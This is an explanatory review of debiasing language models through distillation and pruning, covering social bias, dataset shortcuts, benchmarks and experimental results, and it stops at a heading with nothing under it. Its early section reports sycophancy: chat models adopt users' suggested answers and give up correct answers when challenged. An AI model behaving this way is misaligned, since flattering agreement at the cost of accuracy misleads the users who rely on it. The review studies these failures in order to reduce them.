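# Debiasing language models by distillation or by pruning: effects on general ability and on biases outside the training set

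## The kinds of bias, the two methods and how costs are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During training, it learns many patterns that its users would rather it ignored, such as a link between a seller's surname and a fair price. Debiasing means reducing the effect of those patterns on the model's answers. Some techniques only rewrite the prompt or filter the output. Distillation and pruning change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so their effects stay with the model wherever it runs.

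Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher is less biased, the student should become less biased too. Pruning permanently sets parts of a network to zero if they seem to contribute to the bias. Either method could make the model worse at unrelated tasks, and either could reduce bias only on the examples used for debiasing.

### Three kinds of bias

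Researchers use the word "bias" for several different faults, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Social bias is a difference in a model's output that depends on a person's group, such as race or gender, when the group should not matter. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) gave GPT-4 and five other models the same requests for advice, changing only the name of the person concerned. They used 42 prompt templates and 40 names, and ran each combination 100 times. When asked for an opening offer on a bicycle or a car, GPT-4 suggested a far lower sum if the seller had a name that Americans associate with Black people. The gap nearly disappeared when the prompt gave an estimated value for the item. Names are also only one cue to a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a 2026 audit of medical advice,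 cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues to the same group change a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways. Debiasing a model using names may therefore miss its bias in response to dialect.

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A crude rule for this task is that the second sentence follows if all its words occur in the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 examples that fit this rule and only 261 that contradicted it in MNLI, a widely used training set. A classifier that relies on the rule will conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. McCoy and colleagues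 built a test set, HANS, in which this rule and closely related ones give the wrong answer half the time. Four models that did well on ordinary MNLI questions mostly scored below 10% on that half, where guessing would give 50%.

Cue-induced bias occurs when an irrelevant cue in the prompt changes the model's answer. Its best-known form is sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user's view at the expense of accuracy. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the user suggested it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 23 percentage points more often. Current models vary widely in how often they adopt the user's suggestion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports rates of 21% for Claude Opus 5 and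 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these figures are not error rates.

Models also change their answers when a user pushes back ("Are you sure?"). *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that chat models then abandon 10–80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. It also notes that any such rate depends on both how strongly the cue influences the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. A model could therefore look less sycophantic because it holds its answers more firmly, while still giving the user's claim the same weight.

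The standard for a correct answer depends on the kind of bias. A test of social bias can only compare groups, because a question such as what opening offer to make for a used bicycle has no known right answer. A shortcut test has a true label for every pair of sentences. For a cue, the natural comparison is with the same model's answer when the cue is absent.

### What pruning can remove

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the text as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

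An attention head is one unit of the first part. For each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, adding up to one, and then takes the average of their "value" vectors under those weights. In symbols, its output is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q and K are the matrices that determine how much each token attends to each other token, d is the length of the key vectors in K, and V holds the values. In a prompt about buying a car from Jamal Washington, a head may carry information from the name to the place where the model writes the price. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, remove a head by setting its part of V to zero. Whatever the attention weights are, the head then passes on nothing.

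A neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward layer. It takes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's vector. Setting the activation to zero removes this contribution. Ma and colleagues also count units in the attention matrices as neurons, so their neuron counts cannot be compared directly with those of other studies.

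A weight, which is one entry in one of the matrices, is smaller than a head or a neuron. Removing it cuts a single connection and leaves the rest of the neuron working. Llama-3-8B, the model that Ma and colleagues pruned, has about a thousand heads, about 459,000 feed-forward neurons and eight billion weights. Some methods delete a bias direction instead of any of these units. A bias direction is a pattern across many activations that encodes a group or a biasing cue.

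Debiasing can reduce a model's other abilities because a single unit can serve several functions. For example, a neuron that helps produce a stereotype may also help the model recall which jobs exist. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, silenced the neurons that contributed most to social bias in three models, and accuracy on knowledge tests fell by 1.5 points in one model and 10.3 in another. The affected ability can also be more closely related to the bias. When Shapira and colleagues pruned a tiny set of weights behind sycophancy, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

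### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its usual form. A network ends by producing a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each possible answer i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them. This matters because much of what a teacher has learned lies in the small probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. The ratio shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but probabilities so close to zero barely influence training. At T = 5, if those three digits are the only options, the same scores give roughly 93% for 2,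 6% for 3 and 1.5% for 7, which are large enough for a student to learn from.

The student then trains to match the softened distribution. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

with p for the teacher and q for the student. Where correct labels exist, a second term rewards the student for getting them right. Following *KDExplainer* (2021), but with a factor of T² that Hinton and colleagues recommend, the whole loss is

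L = α · (cross-entropy with the correct label) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T)

The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal from the teacher by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² offsets this so that changing the temperature doesn't also change the balance. In a language model, the "answers" are all the tokens that could come next, and the loss is summed over the positions in the text.

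This formula has no term for bias, so a distilled model becomes less biased only because the teacher's distribution is less biased on the texts in the transfer set, the data on which the student learns to copy the teacher. If that set consists of sentences about women and occupations, the loss does not directly constrain how the student handles arithmetic or religion. A student that starts as a copy of the original model already has its abilities and risks losing them, while a smaller student has to learn some of them from the teacher.

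A student can learn about classes missing from its transfer set, because the teacher's probabilities on other examples carry information about them. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set of a digit classifier. The student at first misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its constant offset for the class "3" was far too low. After they corrected that offset, it classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, without having seen one in training. With a transfer set of only 7s and 8s, the student's test error was 47.3%, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction. The choice of examples in the transfer set therefore still matters. Whether a teacher's debiasing carries over as far beyond those examples has to be tested.

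### Two failures and the tests that detect them

A model loses general capability when it gets worse at tasks unrelated to the bias. Researchers detect this by running the same knowledge, reasoning and text-prediction tests before and after debiasing.

Debiasing overfits to the bias patterns when it works on the prompts, words or groups used to develop it but fails elsewhere. Researchers test for this with a held-out bias, which played no part in the debiasing, or with out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. Chua and colleagues trained on one kind of cue, the user's suggested answer, and tested on eight others. Ma and colleagues used one kind of advice to choose which parts of the model to prune, then tested the result on another kind. For shortcuts, *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) reports accuracy on ordinary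 test data, accuracy on out-of-distribution data, and the gap between them. The gap is misleading on its own because it also shrinks when a model gets worse on the ordinary data.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It might keep all its general knowledge and still quote a lower price when the item is a piano instead of a bicycle. Or it might be unaffected by every new cue because it has stopped responding to most of the prompt.

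### The main measures

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each actual next token. A model that always gives the true next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to broad damage, but because it is an average over ordinary text, it can miss the loss of a skill that such text rarely requires. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) tests knowledge directly with four-option questions in 57 subjects, on which random guessing would average 25%.

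StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two of the three benchmarks that recur for social bias. StereoSet gives each context a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. Its stereotype score is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical continuation to the anti-stereotypical one, with 0.5 as neutral. Its language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, ideally 100. CrowS-Pairs compares two nearly identical sentences, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. Its neutral score is also 0.5, but it has no unrelated option, so it does not measure language modelling ability.

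Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*), whose 325 templates expand into more than 58,000 questions about nine categories of social bias. In one template, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old have organised a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no more information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names. Each version also comes with the opposite question, who was not forgetful. An answer counts as biased if it names the older person for the first question or the younger one for the second.

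For ambiguous questions the score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1]

The score s runs from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 questions, and 30 of its other 40 answers follow the stereotype. The bracket is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, and s = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Because every answer other than "unknown" is wrong here, the formula reduces to the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones, or 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

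### Why a damaged model can look unbiased

That simpler form shows that the score is zero whenever the two kinds of wrong answer are equally common, even if the model behaves in a way nobody would want.

| Behaviour on 100 ambiguous questions | "Unknown" | With the stereotype | Against it | s | Accuracy when the context gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.2 | not specified |
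| Guesses at random | about 33 | about 33 | about 33 | about 0 | about 33% |
| Always names the same group | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Always answers "unknown" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Partial damage to a model also lowers its bias score, but by less. If pruning made the model in the example guess on half the questions and left its behavior on the rest unchanged, s would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. This would look like a success, though the model would have learned nothing about fairness. Parrish and colleagues warn against reading a score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased.

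In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) tested nine small models on BBQ and found that the Qwen2.5 models had bias scores close to zero but F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of only about 16% on ambiguous questions. They call this pattern vacuous neutrality. If F1 is averaged over the three answer positions and each is correct equally often, a model that always picked the same position would score about 17%.

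A model can also appear less biased on the other two kinds of bias because it has become less capable. A classifier that scores under 10% on the hard half of HANS would rise to 50% if it guessed at random. A model that ignores its prompt would also appear less biased, because it cannot follow the user's suggestion. Every claim of successful debiasing therefore needs a capability test as well.

A test of pruning also needs a random-pruning control, a comparison model with the same number of randomly chosen parts removed. If zeroing 500 selected neurons lowers s from 0.20 to 0.05 and zeroing 500 random ones does the same, the selected neurons were not specific to the bias, and general damage is the more likely explanation. If s stays near 0.20 after random pruning, the choice of neurons mattered. Even then, the selected neurons may be more important to the model overall than random ones, so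 the control does not replace the capability test.

Fine-tuning methods such as distillation need a different control, in which the model gets the same amount of further training without the debiasing content. As this control, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on its own answers to ordinary prompts. This training alone reduced the effect of a suggested answer from 23 points to 16.

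## Distillation from a teacher whose outputs have been corrected

Correcting the teacher's outputs can give the student a less biased target without changing the teacher's weights. Researchers run the teacher on a text, alter its output probabilities p, and use the corrected distribution p̃ in place of p in the distillation loss that trains the student. Three methods published between 2022 and 2024 did this with models that are small by today's standards. They compute p̃ in different ways, and each can only remove the bias that its correction covers.

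### Equal probabilities for "he" and "she"

Delobelle and Berendt (2022), in *Fair Distillation*, worked on gender stereotypes in BERT, a model that fills in a masked word instead of predicting the next one. For the sentence "___ is a doctor", BERT gives "he" a higher probability than "she". Their method, FairDistillation, passes each training text through both teacher and student, looks up the teacher's probabilities for the two pronouns, and sets both to their mean:

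p̃(he) = p̃(she) = [p(he) + p(she)] / 2

If the teacher gives "he" 0.6 and "she" 0.2, each becomes 0.4, and the probabilities still add up to one. The rest of the recipe comes from DistilBERT, an earlier half-size copy of BERT, whose loss has three terms:

L = α₁ · L_ce + α₂ · L_mlm + α₃ · L_cos

L_ce measures the mismatch between the teacher's and the student's predictions, L_mlm penalises the student for failing to predict the original word in the text, and L_cos compares the two models' final internal vectors. The equality rule changes only L_ce. It ignores context, so it makes the two pronouns equally likely even in "Mary said ___ was tired". L_mlm instead trains the student to predict "she", the original word. Delobelle and Berendt left L_mlm uncorrected to preserve such signals from context, although it can also reintroduce stereotypes.

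The student had half the teacher's layers (6 instead of 12) and half its parameters. It started from random weights so that it could inherit associations only through the training targets.

The main bias measure was the log probability bias score. It divides the probability of a pronoun in "___ is a doctor" by the pronoun's probability when the job title is also masked, then subtracts the logarithm of this ratio for "she" from the logarithm for "he". Zero is neutral and positive values are stereotypical. The score was 1.16 for BERT and −0.16 for the FairDistillation student. But it was −0.27 for DistilBERT, which was trained without the equality rule, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the rule.

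The student also did worse than DistilBERT on other tasks. It classified 85.5% of film reviews correctly, against 92.8% for DistilBERT, and scored 38.5 against 51.3 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. On the seven other language tasks in the same suite, it scored between 0.3 and 6.4 points lower. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the rule, because DistilBERT also learned from different text, did not start from random weights, and had more film reviews to train on.

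A Dutch experiment in the same paper has a better control, RobBERTje, which is an ordinary distilled version of the teacher, RobBERT. RobBERTje is the same size as the FairDistillation student and learned from a similar amount of text. The two students scored within a point of each other on all four language tasks. At recognising names of people and places, the teacher scored 89.1 and both students scored 82.7, which suggests that compression caused the drop, not the equality rule. In RobBERT's ranked list of candidate words, "she" stood on average 7.5 places below "he". The gap was 6.7 places in RobBERTje and 4.0 in the student trained with the equality rule. The number of professions for which "she" ranked first rose from 1 to 15.

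However, on the log probability bias score, another measure of the same stereotype, the Dutch student did no better than its teacher (1.14 against 1.13), while RobBERTje scored −0.45. Delobelle and Berendt explain that the score divides out a pronoun's general likelihood, which is what their rule corrects.

The rule also works only for words that are a single token. The tokenizer splits many names common in minority groups into several tokens, so the method in this form could not equalise them.

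### Combining a text with its gender-swapped version

Stereotypes also affect the words a model predicts after a pronoun. If a model continues "She works as a" with "nurse", a rule about "he" and "she" does not change that prediction. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, corrected such predictions by giving the teacher two versions of each text, the original and one with gendered words swapped using a dictionary of word pairs (she/he, mother/father). The teacher predicts the next token after each version, and the researchers tried four formulas for combining the two predictions. In the table, p is the probability after the original text and p′ the probability after the swapped text. The example assumes that "nurse" has a probability of 0.10 after "She works as a" and 0.02 after "He works as a".

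| Name | Combined probability, before rescaling to a total of one | "Nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| max | the larger of p and p′ | 0.10 |
| expMean | (p + p′) / 2 | 0.06 |
| mean | √(p · p′), the mean of the logarithms | 0.045 |
| swap | p′ | 0.02 |

With the first three, the target for "nurse" is the same whichever pronoun came before. The student then minimises, over all positions t in the text,

L = Σₜ [ cross-entropy with the actual next token + KL(student ‖ corrected teacher) ]

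Gupta and colleagues dropped the L_cos term of DistilBERT because they saw no good way to correct biased internal vectors. The cross-entropy term still trains the student on the original text, including any stereotypes it contains, so they also tried adding the swapped texts to the training data, which changes both terms. The words were swapped mechanically, and a manual check found mistakes in 22 of 500 swapped texts.

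The teacher was GPT2-small, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, and the student had 6 layers. Training used a tenth of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. To measure bias, the researchers had the models continue 10,195 sentence openings about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who", and counted male-leaning and female-leaning continuations. The balance score is the smaller count divided by the larger, averaged over 18 groups of professions, so 1 means equal numbers.

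| Model | Teacher's predictions | Swapped texts in training | Gender balance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, the teacher | – | – | 0.56 | 25.2 |
| 6-layer student | uncorrected | no | 0.49 | 40.9 |
| 6-layer student | max | no | 0.57 | 41.1 |
| 6-layer student | uncorrected | yes | 0.75 | 40.9 |
| 6-layer student | max | yes | 0.90 | 41.7 |
| Published 6-layer GPT-2, fine-tuned without a teacher | – | yes | 0.87 | 41.6 |

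Compression raised perplexity by almost 16 points, and debiasing added less than one. Correcting the teacher's predictions alone only brought the student's bias back to about the teacher's level. Training on the swapped texts reduced bias much more, and fine-tuning on them without a teacher came close to the best result.

The same pattern appeared when the student was a full-size copy of GPT2-small. Correcting only the predictions left it slightly less balanced than the original (0.49). The full method reached 0.88 with a perplexity of 27.6, against 0.90 and 28.6 for plain fine-tuning, so the main advantage of distillation here was that it preserved some fluency. The gains were smaller in a preliminary version for race, which swapped names and other words between four groups.

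Gupta and colleagues then tested whether models that generate fairer text are also fairer in other respects. One test used embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model, to measure how much closer words for one gender are to words for, say, careers than to words for family. A score of zero means no difference. The best-balanced 6-layer student had stronger associations than the ordinary student on all three versions of the test: 0.53 against 0.31 for career and family, 0.35 against 0.31 for mathematics and arts, and 0.26 against −0.07 for science and arts.

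The other test was occupation classification. The researchers froze each model, trained a simple classifier on top of it to guess a person's profession from a biography, and compared how often it was right for men and for women. The average gap was about 10 percentage points for every model, debiased or not. Deleting words such as "he" and "Mrs" from the biographies before training the classifier reduced the gap to 6.6 points with no loss of accuracy. Some of the bias in this task probably comes from the biographies themselves, and correcting the teacher's text predictions could not remove that part.

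### Averaging over the order of the answer options

Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options appear in a different order. This is a cue-induced bias. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, removed it from the teacher by averaging. For a question with K options, they ask it once for every possible order σ, match the probabilities back to the options, and take the mean for each option a:

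p̃(a) = (1 / K!) · Σ_σ p(a | options in order σ)

With K = 4 answer options there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Suppose a model favours whichever option comes first. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in the 6 orders where that answer is first. In the other 18, it gives the first option 0.5, the right answer 0.3 and the remaining two 0.1 each, so a single call picks the wrong answer in those 18 orders. Averaged over all 24 orders, the right answer gets (6 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.3) / 24 = 0.45 and each wrong answer gets about 0.18, so the averaged model picks the right answer whatever order the options are given in.

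It also needs 24 calls for each question. The student's job is to give the averaged answer after seeing the options in one order only, and its loss is

L = average over questions and orders of KL(p̃ ‖ student given order σ)

Distillation makes the 24 calls per question during training instead of during use. Labelling 30,000 training questions takes 720,000 calls to the teacher, so the student saves computation over averaging only if it will answer more than 30,000 questions. If the teacher returns only text, without probabilities, one can pick random orders and count the answers. Accuracy levelled off at about 32 samples per question.

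The results depended on the difficulty of the task. On RACE++, a set of English reading questions with four options, the teacher was Llama2-7B. Permutation sensitivity is the average distance between a model's answer distributions under two orders of the options, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging lowered the teacher's sensitivity from 0.67 to exactly zero and raised its accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3%. The students were text classifiers of 110 to 330 million parameters, and most of them failed to learn the task. One had a sensitivity of 0.05 but an accuracy of 26.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The best student reached an accuracy of 47.9%.

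Liusie and colleagues therefore built a second kind of student, which also receives one answer sampled from the uncorrected teacher and learns to predict p̃. The best of these had 68.1% accuracy, almost equal to the averaged teacher's. However, its sensitivity was 0.25, presumably in part because the sampled answer still depends on the order. It also needs one call to the large model per question.

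Plain distillation worked on an easier task, choosing the more coherent of two summaries. The teacher, FlanT5-11B, was right 61.6% of the time when it saw the summaries in one order and 68.9% when its outputs were averaged over both orders. A student with 330 million parameters reached 65.1%, and its sensitivity to order was 0.04, compared with 0.42 for the teacher.

These students only choose between options, so they have little general capability to test, and the large model is unchanged. Training and test questions came from the same tasks, and Liusie and colleagues note that they did not examine whether the students work on even slightly different ones.

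### Recent versions with current models

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) applies the averaging idea to models that grade search results. The model reads 20 passages in one prompt and grades each for relevance, but the grades change with the order of the passages. Twenty passages have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so the teacher's grades are averages over ten random ones. The student is trained to minimise the squared difference between its grades and these averages. By default the teacher is the student's own base model, so any gain comes from the training rather than from a stronger teacher.

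Order instability is 0 when every order gives the same ranking and 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated. Qwen3-4B scored 0.298 before training. Distillation from grades based on a single order, the control, lowered this to 0.209, and distillation from averaged grades lowered it to 0.130. About half of the total improvement therefore did not depend on averaging. Ranking quality was almost the same for the two students (0.449 and 0.455, where 1 is perfect).

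An averaged target still leaves a gap, because nothing in the loss compares the student's own grades under different orders. Frohmann and colleagues closed much of it with a direct penalty. The student grades the same passages in two orders, and the loss is

L = average of (s₁ − y)² + λ · average of (sᵢ − s̄)²

where y is the teacher's grade from one order, s₁ and s₂ are the student's grades in the two orders, s̄ is their mean, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Instability fell to 0.083, with ranking quality at 0.459. The penalty gave more stable grades than averaged targets on all 12 base models they tried, and it needs one teacher pass for each example instead of ten. It also helped with a change it was not designed for. When some of the candidate passages were replaced by others, instability was 0.031, against 0.099 for the control.

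Recent work on social bias tends to train students on text written by a large teacher rather than on the teacher's probabilities. Using a strong teacher does not guarantee fairness. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), students of a reasoning model gave stereotyped output on 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. In *FairReason* (2025), Pan, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, write step-by-step answers to BBQ questions, then trained Qwen3-8B on these answers and general reasoning examples. They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the share about bias.

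| Share of bias examples | BBQ score | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 69.5 | 41.2 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 65.4 | 40.1 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 60.7 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 0.86 | 51.5 | 30.0 |

MATH-500 and AIME are tests of competition mathematics. Most of the gain on BBQ came with the first fifth of the data, and so did about half of the loss on MATH-500. But models trained on more bias examples were also trained on fewer reasoning examples, so we can't tell from the table which change hurt their mathematics. The gain on BBQ is weak evidence that bias fell more generally. Pan and colleagues drew about 3,000 training examples at random from BBQ, or roughly nine for each of its templates, so many test questions probably differed from a training question only in a name or a detail.

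In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) avoided that overlap by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on written-out reasoning about SQuAD-v2, a general reading-comprehension set with no focus on bias, and testing it on questions about social groups. Their only correction was to filter the reasoning by whether its final answer was correct. Models trained on reasoning with correct answers were the most accurate in every fairness category, and the gains levelled off after 40% of the examples. SQuAD-v2 includes questions that cannot be answered from its passages, so the model may have learned to admit when a text gives too little information, which is also the right response to an ambiguous BBQ question.

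*Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) studies persuasive messages about climate change and vaccination, written for readers of a given gender, age group and region. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, received pairs of messages that differed only in the reader's gender or age, with instructions to make their tone, certainty, formality and emotional pressure comparable. A filter kept a revised message only if it narrowed the gap in persuasive style by a set amount, still suited its reader, and did not make the other gaps much worse. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, then trained on the best of the remaining messages. Some versions also learned from pairs of a better and a worse message.

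Islam scored every version on five measures: persuasive style, formality, emotion, word choice, and how well the message fitted its reader. No version was best on all five, and improvements carried over unevenly between the two topics and between model families. None of the five measures covers general knowledge or reasoning. As with the pronoun rule and the swapped texts, the comparison can show that a student improved on the measure its correction targeted. A separate test is needed to show whether the student is fairer by another measure or has kept its teacher's other strengths. Cheng and colleagues found that distillation can make a student rely more on dataset shortcuts.

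## Teacher and student compared on ordinary and unusual test cases

A dataset shortcut is harder to correct than a stereotype because it usually gives the right answer. The word-overlap rule gives the right label for about nine in ten of the MNLI examples it covers, whereas neither "he" nor "she" is the correct word in "___ is a doctor". Cancelling the rule's prediction would also discard many correct labels, so *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) keeps the teacher's answer and lowers only its confidence.

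### Lower confidence where the shortcut works

Confidence regularisation was designed to avoid the accuracy that earlier debiasing methods lost on ordinary test cases. The best known of these methods, product of experts, trains the main model together with a weak classifier that uses only the shortcut, and adds the logarithms of their predictions. When the weak classifier already gives the right answer, the main model has little left to learn from that example. It therefore learns mostly from the harder examples and becomes less accurate on ordinary ones. A variant called learned-mixin lets the main model adjust how much it relies on the weak classifier for each example.

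Confidence regularisation also starts with a weak classifier. For MNLI it sees only features such as the percentage of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. The probability it gives to the correct label is the example's bias weight, b. The teacher, a BERT-base model trained on MNLI in the usual way, gives each label j a probability pⱼ, and the softened target is

p̃ⱼ = pⱼ^(1 − b) / Σₖ pₖ^(1 − b)

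The student is another BERT-base model, and it minimises the cross-entropy between this target and its own prediction q:

L = −Σⱼ p̃ⱼ log qⱼ

Suppose the teacher gives 0.90 to "follows", 0.08 to "neutral" and 0.02 to "contradicts", and that b = 0.8 because word overlap makes the answer easy to guess. Raising the three probabilities to the power 0.2 gives 0.979, 0.603 and 0.457, and dividing by their sum gives a target of about (0.48, 0.30, 0.22). With b = 0.1, the target would be (0.87, 0.10, 0.03), almost the same as the teacher's prediction. The formula keeps the labels in the same order and is equivalent to distilling each example at its own temperature, T = 1/(1 − b), which is 5 when b = 0.8.

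Utama and colleagues ran each method five times. The table gives average accuracy on MNLI and on HANS, the test set in which the overlap rules fail half the time.

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.3 | 61.1 | 23.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0 | 64.9 | 19.1 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 69.2 | 13.6 |
| Self-distillation without softening | 84.6 | 64.4 | 20.2 |
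| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 | 69.1 | 15.2 |

Confidence regularisation gained 8 points on HANS and lost nothing on MNLI. Product of experts gained as much on HANS but lost 1.5 points on MNLI, and its gap between the two scores is smaller than confidence regularisation's only because of that loss. Plain self-distillation gained 3.3 points on HANS even though it uses no information about the shortcut.

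The student still relied on the shortcut. One part of HANS contains pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", where the second sentence appears word for word in the first but does not follow from it. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 5.6% to 43.0%, so the debiased model still got most of them wrong.

The method worked less well where the shortcut was more common. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and the weak classifier gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of its training examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. More than half of the softened targets were therefore fairly flat, and the student learned little from them. Accuracy on duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. PAWS is a harder test made of question pairs that share most of their words. Accuracy on its non-duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product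 of experts reached 49.9% on these non-duplicates, but its accuracy on the duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%.

Confidence regularisation also requires someone to know the shortcut in advance. In a follow-up, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), the same researchers trained models on versions of MNLI with an artificial shortcut. When the share of biased examples rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy on test examples that went against the shortcut fell from 78.5% to 61.7%. Accuracy on the original test set fell by only half a point, so that test would hardly have revealed the problem.

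### A comparison across five model sizes

In these experiments the student was as large as its teacher. Most distillation is meant to produce a smaller model, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether debiasing persists when the student is smaller than its teacher. They used text models (BERT and T5) and image models (ResNet and ViT), each in five sizes (tiny, small, medium, base and large). The BERT models range from 2 layers to 24.

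The text models were trained on MNLI and tested out of distribution on HANS, or trained on QQP and tested on PAWS. The image models learned to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with sex in the training photographs, or to tell land birds from water birds, which usually appear against matching backgrounds. For images, out-of-distribution accuracy means accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, such as water birds on land.

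Cheng and colleagues compared standard training with eight debiasing methods, repeating every experiment with three random seeds. Several of the methods are versions of product of experts. Others separate the shortcut from the rest of the model's internal representation, retrain only the last layer, or change how often each example appears in training. The eight methods do not include confidence regularisation.

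For each debiasing method and each pair of teacher and student sizes, the comparison uses three models: a teacher, a smaller student that learned from the teacher while using the same debiasing method, and a model of the student's size trained with the method but without a teacher. The difference between teacher and student measures the total loss of robustness, which combines the effects of distillation and smaller size. Comparing the two small models isolates the effect of distillation.

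### Students and their teachers

Students were usually less accurate than their teachers on both ordinary and out-of-distribution data, and usually had a larger gap between the two. On average, they differed from their teachers by 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 points on out-of-distribution data. Tiny students mostly lost robustness. Students of the large teachers lost more accuracy on ordinary data, which often narrowed the gap without making them any more robust.

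A larger teacher did not reliably produce a more robust student. With standard training and a tiny student, replacing a medium teacher with a base teacher raised the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Tiny students also agreed less often with larger teachers. Transfer worked best between models of similar size.

Cheng and colleagues suggest two reasons: a small student can't represent what a much larger teacher has learned, and training on debiasing and distillation objectives at once makes optimisation harder. Only the first can explain the rise from 6.5 to 8.1, because standard training has no debiasing objective.

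That rise is also small compared with the usual variation between training runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT's HANS scores over three seeds had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after standard training and 4.1 after product of experts. On only the hard examples for the word-overlap rule, product of experts scored 54%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Cheng and colleagues averaged over several models and datasets, which removes some of this noise, but a change of 1.6 points for one pair of sizes is weak evidence.

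Research on pretraining language models gives better evidence that a teacher can be too large. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a larger teacher does not necessarily produce a better student there either. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), stronger teachers help a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then make it worse. Training the student for longer changes which teacher is best. These results concern how well the student predicts text, not its use of shortcuts, but they suggest that the best teacher for a tiny BERT could depend on how long the student is trained. Cheng and colleagues trained all their text models for five passes through the data.

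### The same student with and without distillation

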